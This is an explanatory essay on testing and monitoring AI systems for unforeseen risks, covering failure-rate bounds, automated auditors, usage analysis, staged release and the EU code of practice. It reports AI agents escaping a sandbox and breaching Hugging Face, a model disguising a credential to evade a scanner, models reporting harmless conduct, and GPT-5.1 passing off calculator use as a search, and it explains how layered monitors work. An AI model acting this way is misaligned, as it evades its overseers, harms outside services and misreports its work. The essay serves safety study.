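A car can be dangerous when nothing in it is broken. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers cars whose sensors and software work as designed but can't cope with the situation, along with foreseeable misuse by drivers. It sorts scenarios into four areas, which also suit the company in the invented pathogen example:

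| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A person asks a few biology questions | The model orders laboratory supplies with nobody checking |
| Unknown | A teacher writes quizzes with the model, which nobody has tested | A DNA firm relies on the model to flag dangerous orders |

Developers try to reduce the number of unsafe scenarios, both known and unknown, until the remaining risk is acceptable. For known scenarios, they change the design or restrict the use, then test again. To find unknown ones, they need less targeted methods, such as long drives on varied roads or randomly generated simulations.

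"Unknown" here means missing from the developer's analysis, and even ordinary events can be missing. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but that Uber had not designed the software to consider pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, something local drivers know people do.

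The scheme's weakness is that nobody can measure the unknown area directly. Thousands of uneventful miles in one city are modest evidence of safety in another. A team may also think a use is known because it has a name, as when the DNA firm's sessions are counted as "biology questions".

### Varying several conditions at once

Most of the transfer experiments in the previous sections changed one condition at a time, which can hide the worst combinations. In a crossed design, testers vary the user, the task, the tools and the duration together. Suppose the pathogen company crosses two of these and measures how often its model takes an unsafe action:

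| | Afternoon task | Week-long task |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Tools | 0.3% | 9.4% |

Compared with the top-left cell, a longer task alone adds 0.1 percentage points and tools alone add 0.2. If these effects added up, the last cell would be 0.4%. The real figure is more than 20 times as high, perhaps because the model needs both time and tools to get around a barrier. The average of the four cells is 2.5%, which is far from all four, so the company should report the spread as well as the mean.

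Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Four kinds of user, ten tasks, three sets of tools and three durations make 360 combinations, or 7,200 runs at 20 each, and some of those runs last for weeks. About 40 carefully chosen combinations can still include every pair of conditions. Research on ordinary software gives this shortcut some support. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) found that a single condition was enough to trigger 67% of the failures they examined in a NASA database system, and that one or two conditions accounted for 93%. These percentages may not apply to a language model, whose behaviour can depend on a whole history of messages.

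The high rate in the worst combination may also be due to chance. If the true rate were 2% in all 360 combinations, with only 20 runs each, two or three would show 15% or more by luck. The company should rerun the worst few before redesigning anything around them.

### Setting aside a whole kind of use

A crossed design covers only the conditions that testers chose. To find out whether its results predict performance under other conditions, testers can set aside one whole kind of use, record a prediction for it based on the others, and then run the test. The pathogen company might hold out every task that involves spending money. A random tenth of all its test questions would be a much easier test, because very similar questions would remain in the other nine tenths.

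In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) trained a program to recognise tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals. It was right 93.2% of the time on small patches of tissue held out from the same slides it had trained on, and 70.3% of the time on patches from a hospital it had never seen. Testing it only on patches from the training slides would not have revealed the drop.

A company can roughly estimate the chance that a new use will be worse than every use it has tested, without modeling how the uses differ. If it has tested nine kinds of use and the tenth comes from the same pool, the chance is one in ten. With 99 tested kinds, it falls to one in 100. But customers don't choose new uses at random from a pool. They may seek out exactly the jobs that the tested product couldn't do, such as those that need tools.

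The held-out test also stops being informative once developers have used its result to improve the model, because that kind of use has then become part of development. They then need to test on a new kind of use, and an outside group could keep some in reserve.

### Two formulas for what a sample has missed

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean record is the 95% upper bound, which is approximately

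p ≤ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A company that sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above 0.1%.

The bound holds only if the trials are independent. If the 3,000 trials consist of 100 scenarios repeated 30 times each, and the model nearly always does the same thing when a scenario repeats, the company has learned little more than it would from 100 trials. The bound is then about 3%. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for related questions more than triples the margin of error on some popular AI tests.

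The bound also holds only for the mix of uses in the sample. Suppose 2,970 of the trials were short conversations and 30 were long ones. Thirty trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9.5% in long conversations. If long conversations later grow to half of all use, the overall failure rate could be up to about 4.8%, almost 50 times the original bound, even though the model and the test results are the same.

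The second formula estimates how much of future use will be of a kind that nobody has seen yet. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed it from their wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953. If N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in n sessions, then

share of future sessions of unseen kinds ≈ N₁/n

If 40 kinds of session each appear once in 10,000 sessions, the estimated chance that the next session will be of a new kind is 0.4%. The estimate comes from removing each session in turn and checking whether its kind appears among the rest. Only those 40 sessions have no match, so 40 in 10,000 would have been new.

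The company needs the second formula if it wrote its trials from a list of known kinds of use, because those trials contain no unlisted kinds. Trials drawn at random from real sessions don't need the correction, since they already include rare kinds in proportion to how often they occur, provided that someone would notice a failure. In the worst case, every unseen use fails and the company has to add the 0.4% to its 0.1%, so most of the possible risk comes from uses it didn't test.

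Like the first formula, the Good–Turing estimate fails if the mix of uses changes, because both treat the next session as another draw from the same pool. For example, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% in about a year. When a company lets customers connect ordering systems, new kinds of use will appear that no one could have predicted from earlier sessions. The estimate also depends on how finely someone divides the kinds of use. If the DNA firm's sessions count as biology questions, they add nothing to N₁.

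Both numbers can still be useful if a company recalculates them each week and keeps a separate count for each kind of use. A sudden rise in N₁/n would be a good reason to look at the new sessions.

### Automated auditors

People can write only so many test situations, so developers have begun using AI models to generate them. With Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher writes a short instruction, such as one to find out whether a model will report wrongdoing by its employer. An AI auditor then invents the company, plays the user and the tools, and can go back to try a different approach. Another model scores the transcript. Anthropic ran 111 such instructions on 14 models. Few people would have thought to test whether a model would report plainly harmless conduct, such as putting sugar in sweets, but some of the models tried to do so.

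Bloom, which Anthropic released that December, is narrower. It takes a description of one behaviour and generates many situations to measure how often the behaviour occurs. Anthropic tested it on ten models instructed to behave oddly in different ways, and Bloom distinguished nine of them from the ordinary model. In the tenth case, people who read the transcripts found that the ordinary model behaved much the same. Anthropic's staff also scored 40 transcripts by hand, and the best of 11 AI judges ranked them similarly, with a correlation of 0.86.

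These checks are encouraging for behaviours that somebody has already named, but finding an unnamed one is harder. *AuditBench* (2026) can be used to measure this. It contains 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours and not to admit them. Some auditing tools that did well when tested by themselves did not help much when an AI auditor had to decide how to use them.

Automated auditing avoids relying on a narrow set of hand-written tests. But a thousand situations from one generator may share the same patterns, so they can't count as a thousand independent trials in the first formula. The model being tested may also notice that a situation is invented. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from its automated audits. A later version of Petri therefore checks whether each turn is realistic.

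Evaluations based on real conversations avoid much of this difficulty. In late 2025, OpenAI described a method that removes identifying details from past ChatGPT conversations and has a new model write the next answer. This exposed GPT-5.1's habit of using its web tool as a calculator while presenting the result as a search. The method is weakest when a new model can do new things, because the old conversations contain only requests that people thought worth making to the old model.

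### Watching real use

After release, the company can look at how people use its model, but reading their conversations raises privacy concerns. In December 2024, Anthropic published a system called Clio to address this. An AI model summarises each conversation without private details, and the system groups similar summaries, names the groups and arranges them in a hierarchy. Analysts see the groups instead of the conversations. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

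Clio's main advantage for this purpose is that it needs no predefined categories, so it might put the screening of DNA orders in a group of its own. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT sorted messages into a fixed list, which is good for tracking proportions but can't reveal a category missing from the list.

Clio might also hide the DNA firm's use, because it protects privacy by dropping groups that contain too few accounts, and the firm is one customer however many orders it checks. *Urania* (2025), a successor from researchers at Google, guarantees mathematically that adding or removing one conversation hardly changes the results. This improves privacy but makes rare uses harder to see. A company can let a small authorised team look more closely for safety reasons, as Anthropic does. No such system can monitor a model that customers have downloaded and run on their own computers.

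Knowing what people do is most useful when someone has decided in advance which findings would matter. UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles first published in 2020, does this with safety performance indicators. Each indicator links a measurement to a claim in the safety case and sets a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and somebody has to find out why, even if nobody has been hurt. For example, a car might come too close to cyclists more often than its safety case allows.

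Signposts in assumption-based planning serve a similar purpose for plans. The pathogen company could use the same measure for both, such as the share of conversations that last more than a week. Lee and colleagues also want to link the claims in an AI safety case to live measurements, so that new results update the case.

Indicators guard against a safety case becoming false unnoticed. They don't cover claims that nobody wrote, and an average can stay within its limit while one group of customers is far outside it. Philip Koopman, the engineer who led the writing of UL 4600, also recommends counting surprises, meaning events that the people writing the safety case didn't expect. Someone has to recognise each surprise when it happens, but nobody has to list the possible surprises in advance.

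### Small releases, expiry dates and triggers

A company can limit the damage from risks it has missed by releasing a system in stages. The 3/n rule shows how fast the stages can safely grow. After n sessions without serious harm, the company can rule out a rate above about 3/n. If the next stage is ten times as large, it could still have up to 30 expected harms, whatever n was. Doubling the number of sessions at each stage lowers that figure to six, but getting from 10,000 sessions to ten million then takes about ten stages instead of three.

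The calculation depends on the next users behaving like the last ones, but early users are often employees or keen volunteers. OpenAI's small trial of its flattering GPT-4o update went well partly because people rated an agreeable model highly. A staged release protects best against harms that appear quickly and visibly, and does little against harm that takes months to develop.

Expiry dates deal with slow change. Reviewers criticised DeepMind's four-month limit because no measurable sign accompanied it, but a date, unlike a sign, makes the case lapse without anyone having to notice anything. Expiry dates are too slow for rapid change. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July 2026, and on 11 July its agents were breaking into Hugging Face. No plausible expiry date would have fallen in between. People who renew a case every quarter may also stop reading it.

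For fast changes, the company needs a trigger that withdraws the case and sets off a specific action. For example, eWeek reported that OpenAI has a rule that work halts if staff can't clear a security alert within 30 minutes. With the rule set beforehand, the people on call don't have to argue for stopping an expensive run while colleagues wait for its results. However, people will push to loosen a trigger that goes off too often, and stopping a system doesn't undo what it has already done. The RobotCorp team listed code already inside shipped products as one of the timing problems for its plan to take down affected systems. That code would keep running in customers' factories after the coding agent was withdrawn.

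### Replaying the July attack

OpenAI has tried to make its tests more realistic by building them from its long-running model's misbehaviour. It reports that improving performance on these tests also led to safer behaviour in internal use.

OpenAI acknowledged a flaw in its replay of that model's old situations. The model makes partly random choices and the rebuilt surroundings are imperfect, so it may not misbehave a second time. A replay without incident could therefore mean that the safeguards worked or that there was no misbehavior to catch.

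OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded activity from the July attack on Hugging Face. In the replay, the monitors alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the actual detection of suspicious activity to 19 July, six days after the breach ended. OpenAI believes the earlier warning would have given its staff time to intervene before the agents reached outside services, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

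The replay is weaker evidence than those times suggest. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* points out that OpenAI ran it itself and that no independent validation has appeared. OpenAI's engineers already knew what had happened when they improved the monitors. Recorded agents also can't react to a monitor, whereas OpenAI's long-running model had disguised a credential to get past a scanner. A monitor that flagged everything would pass the test too, so the result means little without a false alarm rate. An alert also only notifies people, who may let the run continue, as OpenAI's staff did in late June after tracing an alert to the same set of tests.

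The replay probably shows more than readiness for the last attack. OpenAI had not been running these monitors on the evaluations where the incident began, so part of the improvement comes from switching them on, and wider coverage should help against other kinds of failure. The monitors also caught a case that OpenAI did not know in advance. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a gap in the handling of web addresses. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused the training of its most advanced models for 11 days. The route was new, but an agent getting out of its sandbox is a familiar kind of failure, so this case provides little evidence about harms that look different, such as a month of slightly bad advice.

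OpenAI has taken some steps against unfamiliar failures. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a first layer of monitoring that looks for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. A random 5% of what this layer passes as harmless still goes to the next layer, a model that reviews the agent's reasoning and actions. A failure that the first layer misses once has a 5% chance of being in that sample, but one it misses 60 times has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The reviewing model still has to recognise it. Training runs for OpenAI's most advanced models skip the first layer, so the reviewing model reads all of them.

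OpenAI reported in November that it also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. Transluce, one of its new outside assessors, will look for what OpenAI's alignment tests miss, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

A fairer replay would hold out some incidents, preferably of a different type from the rest. Engineers would tune the monitors on the other incidents, then test them on the ones held out. There may be enough incidents to do this. California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Even if a court accepted only half of them, 40 incidents would make a much better test than one.

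### What the EU's code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes many of these designs. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. They must also use a structured process to look for others.

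Signatories have to develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, in appropriate number and detail. They have to test the model in the way they expect people to use it, including its tools and the software around it. They also have to do some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour.

The code also requires signatories to monitor how their models perform in use after release, and suggests methods such as user feedback and channels for reporting incidents. Signatories must generally give independent evaluators free access to the model too. A company's report to the EU's AI Office must explain why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The company must update the report if it has reason to think the explanation no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained new tools or people are using it very differently.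 For its most capable models, it must generally update the report at least every six months. It must also submit a first report on any serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

As written, this is closer to a maintained safety case than most companies' own frameworks were in 2025. Its value depends largely on how a company interprets "appropriate", since the company could decide that a few scenarios resembling its existing tests are enough. The scenarios also concern systemic risks, so a company doesn't have to write one about a DNA firm relying on a model that lacks the relevant knowledge.

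OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. It's also unclear whether that wording would have covered a hacking test of an unreleased research model in July.
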